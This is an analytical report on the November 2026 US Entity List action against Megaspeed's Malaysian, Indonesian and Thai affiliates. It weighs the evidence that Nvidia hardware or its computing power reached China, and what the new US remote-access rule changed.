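BIS filed the rule at 5.15 a.m. Malaysian time on 24 November 2026, and The Star published MSFusion's response at 11.25 that morning in *M'sian firm on US trade blacklist denies equity links with S'porean entity* (2026). MSFusion said that it had no equity links with Megaspeed and operated without external control.

If WFCT still owns all of MSFusion, the company's denial of external control can't be literally true, because a sole shareholder can normally appoint and remove directors. MSFusion presumably meant that Megaspeed does not control it, which is harder to check.

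Twenty-five minutes after The Star published the denial, Liang described MSFusion in The Straits Times as a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. An update at 12.41 p.m. kept the description. The newspaper had earlier used Megaspeed's 2024 accounts to map the group, so it may have been describing the ownership in 2024.

Megaspeed has known affiliates in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Australia and the United States. If those are the five markets of the seven subsidiaries in the accounts, at least one market had more than one, and Malaysia would have had two if MSFusion was among the seven. This is consistent with what The Edge found but is only weak evidence for it, because the extra subsidiaries could have been in the other four markets.

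Megaspeed's own list is good evidence that it owned MSFusion in 2024. The United States had not yet blacklisted either company, and Megaspeed had no obvious reason to claim a subsidiary it didn't own.

### The change of owner

Faisal does not report when WFCT acquired the shares, what it paid or who sold them. A sale before June 2025, when American agents visited Megaspeed, could have been ordinary business. A later sale might have been an attempt to keep a company that could still buy chips, because a supplier that looked up MSFusion's shareholder would no longer have found Megaspeed. But MSFusion's managers might also have wanted to get away from a parent under investigation.

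It is also unclear who owns WFCT, because the Cayman Islands, where it is registered, does not publish the names of companies' shareholders. This makes MSFusion's independence difficult for an outsider to check. Registering there is not suspicious in itself, and many investment funds and large Chinese companies do it, including Alibaba's parent company.

If the people behind Megaspeed also own WFCT, MSFusion and Megaspeed are sister companies. MSFusion could then be technically correct in denying an equity link, because neither company would hold shares in the other, even though the same people controlled both. If WFCT belongs to an unrelated investor, the denial is much more meaningful.

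WFCT's ownership also matters under the 2023 chip rules. A Cayman registration doesn't show where MSFusion's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a supplier of advanced chips would have had to find out who owned WFCT.

### Business ties without shared ownership

Even after a genuine sale, MSFusion could still lease data-centre space for Megaspeed, run servers for it or lend it staff. Apex, for example, has close ties to Megaspeed but no known shares in it.

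MSFusion may also owe Megaspeed money. Megaspeed's subsidiaries owed it US$2.9 billion at the end of 2024, but the published figure is a total for all of them, so it doesn't show whether MSFusion owed anything. If MSFusion did owe money, selling its shares would not have cancelled the debt, and Megaspeed could have kept a lot of influence over a company it no longer owned.

Shared directors or staff would be better evidence of a continuing connection. Press reports have not identified anyone who worked for both companies, but they have not named MSFusion's directors either, so the lack of a known overlap is weak evidence that the two are independent. The strongest physical link is that MSFusion's unit at Eko Galleria is next door to the one BIS lists for Speedmatrix.

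### No specific Nvidia purchase

No public report appears to attribute a particular purchase, import or shipment of Nvidia hardware to MSFusion. BIS made only a general accusation against the company, the same one it made against the other six companies.

MSFusion does not appear in the published summaries of the Reuters records, but these cover only some of the 110 approvals and do not always include the names of the companies involved. For example, MSFusion could have been a party to some of the cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

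MSFusion could also have bought the two batches of servers for Apex that match no published Speedmatrix order, but nothing connects them to MSFusion in particular. The two batches would have cost about US$760 million at the price Speedmatrix agreed to pay Aivres.

Trade records suggest that Speedmatrix was the group's main importer. Culper put Speedmatrix's imports at US$4.6 billion, which was also Bloomberg's minimum for the whole group's Nvidia hardware. The two figures cover different periods and goods, so the difference between them is not MSFusion's share. But Speedmatrix imported enough to account for much of the group's known hardware, so MSFusion probably imported little of it, at least after 2024.

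On 13 November, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, announced its inquiry into possible re-exports by Megaspeed and Speedmatrix but did not mention MSFusion. The omission is only weak evidence that MSFusion had no part in the trade, because MITI was responding to Megaspeed's claim that the ministry had cleared Megaspeed.

Malaysia may eventually collect better information. Faisal reports that MITI plans a law requiring data centres to disclose their operators, graphics processor imports, electricity use and the very large cloud companies they serve. If MSFusion runs a data centre, it would have to disclose this information. If it only rents space, its machines might still be counted in the landlord's figures.

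### Why BIS may have listed it, and what has happened since

BIS may have found MSFusion in Megaspeed's 2024 accounts and missed the change of owner. In that case, the listing would rest partly on outdated information, and MSFusion could use that to support a request for removal. But a parent's accounts don't normally give four addresses for a subsidiary, so BIS probably looked at other records too. If it checked the Malaysian register recently, it would have seen WFCT's name and may have found the transfer itself suspicious.

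MSFusion could strengthen its case by disclosing who owns WFCT, when the shares changed hands and what contracts it has had with Megaspeed. It would also need to account for any advanced chips it has handled.

Malaysia's notice to data-centre operators covers MSFusion regardless of who owns it. If MSFusion has servers in rented space, it may soon have to move them. If it has none, the US listing is probably the bigger problem, because a technology company would struggle without American equipment and software.

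Unlike Speedmatrix, MSFusion does not appear to have publicly lost a landlord, supplier or customer by early December. There has also been no public sign that it has asked to be removed from the Entity List or filed a lawsuit.

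## PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand)

BIS lists PT Megaspeed under Malaysia, but the company is almost certainly Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Megaspeed's internal records contain plans for a project in Indonesia and a data centre in Bangkok. No public document shows that either PT Megaspeed or Megaspeed (Thailand) received an Nvidia processor.

### Where PT Megaspeed is based

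Megaspeed owns a company in Jakarta called PT Megaspeed International Indonesia, as Soeriaatmadja reports in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). BIS's entry omits "Indonesia" from the name. The company's listed address is the fifth floor of Cyber 1, a building in South Jakarta, but the company was not on the tenant list when The Straits Times checked on 13 November 2026. A receptionist said it worked out of the office of MettaDC, an Indonesian data-centre company, and an officer at MettaDC confirmed this. The officer said Megaspeed also rented space in a facility owned by another data-centre company, HDC, in the Jababeka industrial estate, 45 kilometres east of Jakarta.

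Indonesian law normally requires a limited company to have at least two shareholders, so someone besides Megaspeed probably holds at least a small stake. An extract from Indonesia's company register would show any other shareholders and the company's exact name.

Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, objected to BIS's entry the day after the filing. According to Faisal, MITI said PT Megaspeed was Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, was not registered in Malaysia, and did not operate or rent a data centre there. 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026) reports a weaker claim, that MITI had no record of the company operating or renting data-centre space. On 25 November, 蕃新聞 could not find the original statement on the ministry's website or at Bernama, the national news agency.

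Several outlets reported a statement by MITI, but its exact wording is uncertain. According to The Star's *Two Malaysian entities added to US BIS entity list* (2026), the ministry said that only two of the seven companies were listed under Malaysia. This is wrong, because the US list has three under Malaysia. MITI presumably meant that only two of the companies were Malaysian.

The difference between the two versions matters because MITI can check in minutes whether a company is registered, but ruling out a tenancy is harder. Malaysia has not yet passed the law that would make data centres disclose more about their business.

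PT Megaspeed could also have received goods in Malaysia without being registered there. If it had servers delivered to Speedmatrix, for example, the shipping documents would list Speedmatrix's addresses, and BIS could have copied them. Or BIS may have made a mistake. The FBI had asked Indonesian police about Megaspeed before the listing, so some American investigators knew about the Indonesian business, but they may not have told the officials who drew up the list. Reports from the days after the listing mention no correction by BIS.

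### What the Malaysian heading changes for an exporter

The country heading under which PT Megaspeed is listed makes very little difference to an exporter that knows it is selling to the company. An American network switch for PT Megaspeed needs a licence whether it is going to Jakarta or Johor. Advanced chips generally need one in both places anyway, because the 19 November rule also covers Indonesia, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

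The heading matters more to an exporter who has not made the connection. An order from PT Megaspeed International Indonesia in South Jakarta would closely match the name in BIS's entry but not the address or country, and a hurried clerk might conclude it was a different company. An order placed in MettaDC's name for delivery to the shared office would not match the entry at all.

Because the entry omits the word "Indonesia", the company's lawyers could also argue that it does not refer to PT Megaspeed International Indonesia. Megaspeed's own listing does not extend to its subsidiaries while BIS's affiliates rule is suspended, so the Indonesian company is covered only if it is the one BIS named. The argument would be weak unless a second PT Megaspeed exists, and MITI has already identified the listed company as the Indonesian subsidiary. BIS could settle the matter by adding the full name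 and the Jakarta address to the entry. If the affiliates rule returns, it will probably cover the Indonesian company anyway.

Malaysia's notice to data-centre operators may not affect PT Megaspeed, which, according to MITI, has no space in Malaysia. The notice does not require HDC to do anything about the space in Jababeka, Indonesia.

### The Indonesian loans and the 625 systems

The Reuters records include loans involving Megaspeed's "Indonesian subsidiary". The Straits Times does not name the subsidiary, give the size of the loans or report who lent to whom. The subsidiary is probably PT Megaspeed, since no other Indonesian subsidiary has come to light. Megaspeed was probably the lender, since its subsidiaries already owed it a great deal of money. The loans could have paid for servers, or equally for rent or a deposit on a building.

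The records also include an Indonesian project with Apex for 625 systems, under an arrangement worth about US$340 million. The published summary does not identify the site, the type of system or the Megaspeed company responsible.

The US$340 million works out at US$544,000 per system, about a sixth of what Speedmatrix agreed to pay for a GB300 rack and more than twice what it agreed to pay for an H100 or H200 server. If it was a purchase price, the systems were probably eight-processor servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If it was rent, they could have been older servers, because US$544,000 over three years comes to about US$2.60 an hour for each of eight processors, an ordinary price for renting an H100 or H200 in 2025.

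In either case, 625 eight-processor servers would hold 5,000 processors and need roughly 6 to 9 megawatts before cooling. That is less than the 18 megawatts Speedmatrix rented from DayOne, and a single rented hall could supply it. The space in Jababeka might have been meant for this project, but nobody has reported a connection.

The 625 systems are a separate entry from the 615 in one of Apex's March 2025 deposits, and that deposit was worth more than six times as much. The number 625 also matches none of the eight Apex batches that Caixin published. The evidence for the Indonesian project is therefore much weaker than for the Malaysian orders, where the quantities Apex ordered match those Speedmatrix bought. Reuters could not establish which of the recorded deals went ahead.

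### The disputed police search in Indonesia

Indonesian police searched PT Megaspeed's premises earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request, according to a senior government official who spoke to Soeriaatmadja anonymously. The official said officers found server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked, but no graphics processors.

The national police chief, Suyudi Ario Seto, denied on 17 November that any search had taken place. He confirmed that the FBI had made a request, but said it had not yet led to a search and that the criminal investigation department was looking into the matter (Yunizar, 2026, *Kapolri Akui Ada Permintaan dari FBI, tapi Tepis Kabar Penggeledahan Kantor Megaspeed*). *Ramai Dikabarkan Digeledah FBI, Kapolri Bongkar Fakta Sebenarnya soal Kantor Megaspeed* (Simbolon, 2026) reports that the denial referred specifically to the office of PT Megaspeed International Indonesia.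 According to *Kapolri Sebut FBI Minta Polri Usut Penjualan Chip Nvidia* (Hutasoit, 2026), the FBI wanted the police to trace Megaspeed's alleged sales of Nvidia chips to China.

Less than an hour before publishing the denial, the same news site published Yunizar (2026). *Mabes Polri-FBI Geledah Kantor Megaspeed di Jakarta, dalami Dugaan Penyelundupan Chip Nvidia* reported that the coordinating minister for politics and security, Dudung Abdurachman, had acknowledged a joint search by police and the FBI. But the article quotes him saying only that the authorities were looking into the matter and could not yet prove it. He did not mention a search in the quoted remarks, so they are weak evidence that it happened.

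Both the anonymous official and the police chief could be telling the truth if officers visited with the occupier's consent. A formal search in Indonesia normally needs a court's permission, so the police chief might not count a voluntary inspection as a search. Otherwise, one of them is wrong. The police chief spoke on the record, but he had a reason to play down a sensitive operation with a foreign agency.

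The location is uncertain too. Soeriaatmadja describes a search of the company's office, but he also asked the head of the criminal investigation department when police had searched Megaspeed's facilities in Jababeka, and got no reply. Unused server racks would be normal in a newly rented data hall but odd in a shared fifth-floor office in Jakarta.

Even if the official described the scene accurately, empty racks are weak evidence of smuggling. An ordinary rack is a metal cabinet, and its servers often arrive separately. Megaspeed may have sent the servers elsewhere, or it may have prepared the site for a project that never started, possibly the one for the 625 systems.

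The official also alleged that most of the Nvidia hardware bought by Megaspeed companies had probably gone to Indonesia, and said investigators believed that much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet. He did not give Soeriaatmadja a shipment date, a quantity or a recipient, and did not say that PT Megaspeed itself had sent the goods.

The first part of the allegation is hard to reconcile with the trade records, which show that Speedmatrix imported goods worth billions of dollars into Malaysia. Much of Megaspeed's hardware would have had to leave Malaysia again for most of it to have reached Indonesia. This is possible, since nobody has publicly accounted for the servers that were at Bridge's site in 2025, but moving that much hardware would have been a huge operation.

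Private jets could not easily have carried most of Megaspeed's hardware. An eight-processor server weighs about 130 kilograms, and a large business jet can take perhaps 2.5 tonnes, or about 20 servers. Moving half of the 136,000 processors Megaspeed has reportedly bought would take more than 400 flights. Smugglers could make fewer flights by carrying only the processor boards or by chartering a cargo plane. A few jets could still have carried several hundred processors worth tens of millions of dollars, so the method is more believable for a small consignment.

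Customs declarations and serial numbers would be much better evidence than the official's account. Indonesian customs should have a record of any servers that entered the country openly, and the serial numbers would show whether Speedmatrix had imported them into Malaysia first.

### Megaspeed (Thailand) and the Bangkok data centre

Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. has an address in Pathum Wan, a central district of Bangkok. The Straits Times calls it Megaspeed's Thai unit, but the size of Megaspeed's stake is unclear. Thailand restricts majority foreign ownership in many service businesses, so Megaspeed may have a Thai partner, or it may have obtained permission to own the whole company.

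BIS lists Megaspeed's old name, 7Road International, as an alias of the Thai company. The company's registration date would help explain why. If it dates from before March 2023, when Megaspeed dropped the name, it may have begun as part of the old gaming business. If it is newer, BIS most likely copied the alias from Megaspeed's entry.

In its one known purchase, the company agreed to buy US$22 million of non-Nvidia components for 85 racks of servers with Nvidia's GB200 processors. The racks were due to go into a Bangkok data centre in April 2025. The Straits Times does not name the data centre or the supplier.

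The components, at about US$259,000 a rack, were a small part of the project. If each rack was the 72-processor model that Megaspeed advertised, the 85 racks would have held 6,120 processors. They would have cost about US$275 million at the price Speedmatrix later agreed to pay for GB300 systems, more than twelve times as much as the components. The published records do not show who was to buy the processors, or whether anyone did.

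The components could have been power equipment, cooling, cables or storage. Networking equipment from two Chinese suppliers, Ruijie and Accelink, also appears in the Reuters records, but the published summary does not connect it to Bangkok. Buying parts like these suggests that Megaspeed was serious about the project, since they would have been of limited use without the racks, but it does not show that the racks arrived.

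They may have been late. GB200 racks only began to reach customers in quantity in early 2025, so an April installation would have been among the first in the region. Each rack also draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so the building would have needed more than 10 megawatts of power and a cooling system that many older data centres could not provide. A two-month delay would have taken the project past Nvidia's June decision to stop selling to Megaspeed, although Speedmatrix could still order from Aivres after that.

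If the racks did arrive in April 2025, the supplier would generally not have needed a US licence unless the Thai company's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 13 May 2025 BIS said it would require additional licences for advanced AI chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand, citing known cases of diversion. The report does not link any of those cases to Megaspeed (Thailand).

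Thai import declarations could show whether the racks entered the country, and the data centre's electricity bills could show whether anyone switched them on. The customer is also unknown, because the figure of 85 matches none of Apex's published orders. Neither BIS's rule nor Reuters' account of the records alleges that Megaspeed (Thailand) shipped anything to China.

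## Whether the hardware or its computing power reached China

At least one rack of restricted Nvidia processors appears to have reached Shanghai after its maker shipped it to Malaysia, but there is no public evidence that any of the six companies handled it. The evidence for remote access is stronger, because Alibaba's subsidiary Apex ordered a very large amount of computing power from Megaspeed. However, supplying computing power remotely was often legal until November 2026.

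### The rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, four days after the listing, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, the reporters identified the equipment from loan documents that the companies had submitted to Chinese regulators. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell processors, to secure a loan of 96 million yuan (US$14 million), and the documents included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack.

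Gigabyte traced the number to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). It said the rack should not have been in Shanghai and that it could not explain how it got there. *自家AI伺服器遭爆流入中國、盤中挫逾半根停板！ 技嘉急澄清* (黃, 2026) reports that Gigabyte could not yet confirm the rack was in Shanghai. The company was checking customs papers and had asked the customer for proof of where the rack went.

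The rack is probably in Shanghai. Its serial number appears in a loan document, and a bank lending US$14 million would normally inspect its collateral. The borrower must also have seen the rack or its paperwork to know the number. This is not proof, because a dishonest borrower could have copied the number from a rack that never left Malaysia. Sending the rack to Shanghai would have required a US licence, and nobody has reported that one existed.

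The loan was more than four times the US$3.23 million that Speedmatrix agreed to pay for a GB300 system in July 2025. Shuoyao may have pledged other property as well, or these racks may cost far more in China.

Gigabyte has not named the Malaysian customer and declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. It called the rack a sample machine and believed it had since sent the customer only small quantities. That doesn't sound much like Speedmatrix, which ordered such racks by the hundred from Aivres. A reseller or a small cloud company would fit better, although Speedmatrix could have been trying out a second supplier. Nothing published connects Gigabyte with MSFusion, the other Malaysian company on the list.

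According to shipping records that Reuters reviewed, Megaspeed's subsidiary in Indonesia, PT Megaspeed, brought in Nvidia hardware from 2024 to 2026, and one of its suppliers was Giga Computing, which belongs to Gigabyte. The records are the best public evidence that the subsidiary received Nvidia equipment, though "hardware" could be networking gear rather than processors. They also slightly support the anonymous Indonesian official's statement that Megaspeed's hardware had gone to Indonesia. They do not connect PT Megaspeed to the Shanghai rack, which Gigabyte shipped to a different country.

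Shuoyao told Bloomberg that its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", a description that doesn't specify what the two companies traded.

US officials may already know who the customer was. Gigabyte says it had American permission to export the rack, according to DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026). It is not clear why Gigabyte would have needed permission, because in late 2025 suppliers did not generally need a US licence for Malaysia unless the buyer was Chinese-owned. BIS may have imposed an extra requirement on Gigabyte by letter, as it can for individual suppliers. If Gigabyte applied for a licence, the application should have named the buyer and the end user. Yet Gigabyte said on 30 November that no US official had contacted it about the rack.

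### Other servers at the same site

Two days before Bloomberg's report, Reuters reported that a credit registry run by China's central bank listed a larger quantity of equipment. Companies linked to Alice Huang had raised money against up to 764 servers and computing modules worth US$270 million, according to The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). Much of the equipment was at the Shanghai site where Bloomberg found evidence of the Blackwell chips.

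The table combines the main findings of the two investigations.

| Company | Equipment | Financing | Nvidia chip identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Shuoyao | A GB300 rack | Loan of 96 million yuan | Yes |
| Shanghai Kezhan | A GB200 server and 32 H200 servers | Loan of 90 million yuan, late 2025 | Yes |
| Century Litong | Up to 512 servers valued at 1.42 billion yuan | Five leasing deals, May to December 2024 | No |

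None of the three is among the six companies listed with Megaspeed. Century Litong was an Nvidia preferred cloud partner, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026), so it may have bought some equipment from Nvidia legally. Reuters found that the central-bank records did not show whether the servers contained banned chips, or when and how they entered China.

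A Century Litong deal for 128 servers with eight processors each listed their computing power as "989 PFLOPs". This figure suggests powerful chips, because an H100 or H200 has a 16-bit speed of 989 teraflops. Someone may have copied the speed of one chip and written petaflops, which are a thousand times larger, by mistake. But the H800 has the same speed, and Nvidia could sell it to China until October 2023, so any powerful chips in the servers could have reached China legally.

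The registry valued those servers at up to US$450,000 each, compared with about US$244,000 for each H100 server that Speedmatrix ordered. If Chinese buyers paid that much, a smuggler could have made about US$200,000 per server before costs. But the valuations may be inflated, since a borrower benefits from a high one, and they may include networking equipment.

At least some of Century Litong's servers probably didn't come from Megaspeed. Century Litong's first leasing deal dates from May 2024, a month before Megaspeed's first Nvidia shipments in Bloomberg's customs data. Reuters had also found in April 2024 that Chinese buyers were getting restricted Nvidia chips from local resellers, in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro.

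If each of the 764 machines held eight processors, they held about 6,100 in total, less than 5 per cent of the 136,000 that Megaspeed has reportedly bought. A separate inventory at the site listed more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 networking cards, which link servers into a cluster. An H100 server typically uses one card per processor, so the site may have been equipped for about 10,000 processors, though the cards also work with other companies' chips.

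### Nvidia's inspections and the missing space

Nvidia's inspections are the main evidence against large-scale smuggling. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites several times in 2025 and saw a very large number of servers at the Bridge data centre in Malaysia that autumn, so Megaspeed could not have sent those servers to China before then.

Bloomberg found that Nvidia had undercounted the chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners by 50,000 when it reported them to US officials. If Nvidia's inspectors used the same figure, they could have accounted for every chip they expected to see and still missed 50,000. They would also have needed to check serial numbers, because a company can move servers between visits and show the same ones twice.

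The checks Nvidia has described also came too early to show where the servers at Bridge went after Megaspeed lost its space there, and they may have missed the GB300 chips that arrived in November 2025.

By a rough estimate, Megaspeed's known data-centre capacity could power only about half of the 136,000 processors it bought. An eight-processor H100 or H200 server needs about 10 kilowatts, so that many processors would need about 170 megawatts before cooling. Blackwell racks need more per processor. Bridge had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed, and Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from DayOne.

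The 96 megawatts in Megaspeed's agreement with YTL would roughly cover the shortfall, if the site was ready and Megaspeed used it. Megaspeed also had smaller leases whose capacity is not public, space in Indonesia, and perhaps servers in storage. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, though it is a good reason to ask for an inventory. The shortfall mainly concerns Speedmatrix, which imported most of the group's known hardware.

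### Malaysia's customs check and permit rule

On 13 November, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, announced its customs check on Megaspeed and Speedmatrix and promised to work with Singapore and the United States to strengthen safeguards, AsiaOne reports. Six days later, a deputy minister told Parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The government does not appear to have published a result by early December.

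The check will be easier for shipments after July 2025, when Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips, because MITI can compare customs declarations with the permits it has issued. Earlier shipments have no permits to compare, and a smuggler may have described the servers as something else or not declared them at all. A clean customs record would therefore be only moderate evidence that no servers left Malaysia.

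Imports needed no permit because the law behind the rule, the Strategic Trade Act 2010, covers goods leaving Malaysia or passing through it, not goods arriving for use there. The Act is meant to keep sensitive goods from weapons programmes and other dangerous users abroad. Malaysia also wants data centres, and an import permit would have delayed every operator's equipment.

If the Shanghai rack was exported from Malaysia, the permit rule applies, because Gigabyte shipped the rack in late 2025. The exporter would have needed MITI's permission as well as an American licence, and Malaysia could prosecute the exporter under its own law without having to enforce US controls. However, the customs check is publicly known to cover only Megaspeed and Speedmatrix, and the exporter may be neither.

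### Who used the computing power

Apex's contracts make it very likely that Megaspeed supplied computing power to Alibaba's group, but they don't show who used it. Alibaba could have trained its own models, rented the machines to other Chinese companies or served customers in South-East Asia.

The Reuters records do not show hardware reaching China, and they do not identify the end users or show whether Chinese companies had remote access, AsiaOne reports. Reuters could not confirm which of the recorded deals went ahead, according to The Straits Times, so some may not have.

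These gaps are partly due to the documents being contract approvals, which record what a company intends to buy or sell. They would not normally list who logged in to a server. Login records, customer accounts and network traffic would be much better evidence of remote use. A smuggler would also be unlikely to send a shipment to China through the ordinary approval process, so the absence of one from the records is only weak evidence that none took place. The approvals also stop in 2025, before the February 2026 deadline for some of Apex's capacity.

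Remote access gave Alibaba less reason to smuggle processors. If it could legally use thousands of them in Malaysia, moving them to China would have added a serious legal risk. Some Chinese customers might still have wanted the hardware in China, for example because they could not send sensitive data abroad, and a smuggler could have sold to them without Alibaba's knowledge.

### What US law allowed before November 2026

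The EAR restrict the movement of goods, software and technical information. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS advised that a company providing computing power over a network was supplying a service, not exporting the computer. When it tightened the chip rules in October 2023, BIS asked for comments on remote access but did not generally restrict it. A Chinese company could therefore often rent a server in Malaysia that nobody could have sold to the company without a licence.

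One exception was that the chip supplier needed a licence if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, whoever the customers were. In May 2025 BIS also warned that suppliers could need one if they knew a cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese customers with weapons or military-intelligence uses. No public evidence shows that Apex had such a purpose.

The hardest legal question about Apex is whether it only rented computing power or was the real buyer of the servers. The 2023 rules were meant to stop suppliers from shipping restricted chips that someone else had acquired on a Chinese company's behalf. A prosecutor could argue that Megaspeed was buying for Alibaba. Apex's deposits would have covered most of the hardware's cost, Speedmatrix's orders matched Apex's, and Apex took a security interest in the equipment.

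Megaspeed could answer that Speedmatrix owned the machines and kept them running. The EAR define an end user as the person who "receives and ultimately uses" the goods, and a customer who logs in remotely never receives them. On the public evidence, Megaspeed's argument looks stronger, but a contract that let Apex take the servers at the end of the term would weaken it considerably.

No such argument applies to shipping the same servers to China, which would have required a US licence regardless of who owned them or what the rental contract allowed. Proof that Apex rented thousands of servers in Malaysia therefore doesn't establish an offence, but finding one of those servers, identified by its serial number, in a Chinese data centre would be strong evidence of one.

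Gigabyte, a server supplier, says it told customers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies and required them to promise in writing not to divert servers. If PT Megaspeed bought servers on those terms and used them for its recorded Indonesian project with Apex, it may have broken its contract with Gigabyte without breaking US law. It is not known when Gigabyte introduced the rental condition or whether the project went ahead.

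### What the 19 November rule changed

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) BIS probably would not have needed the rule if earlier ones had already covered most remote access.

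The main change is that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

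Apex is covered because its parent, Alibaba, is headquartered in China. Its orders total more than 150,000 processors, which would very probably count as significant. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. Alibaba could use that exemption for part of its retail business but not to train a large language model.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre later starts supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company, the data centre's owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, needs a licence. A data centre that was already doing so before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's text.

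That deadline matters for Speedmatrix if it is still supplying Apex. It would need a licence, and approval is unlikely while both companies are on the Entity List. A landlord that only rents space to Speedmatrix may also worry that BIS will treat it as the data centre's operator, which gives it another reason to end the lease.

The second change requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for buyers and users with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, if the supplier reports the transaction.

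Megaspeed's Singaporean ownership no longer exempts its suppliers from needing a licence for Malaysia, so who owns Swiftdata matters mostly for past shipments. The rule does not retroactively ban renting computing power to Apex in 2024 or 2025, though a court could still find that those deals broke the earlier rules.

BIS cited the risk of diversion as its reason for listing the six companies only four days after it began requiring a licence for much of the remote supply of computing power to Chinese companies. It may therefore have feared that Speedmatrix would keep supplying Apex remotely without a licence, rather than that anyone would ship servers to China.
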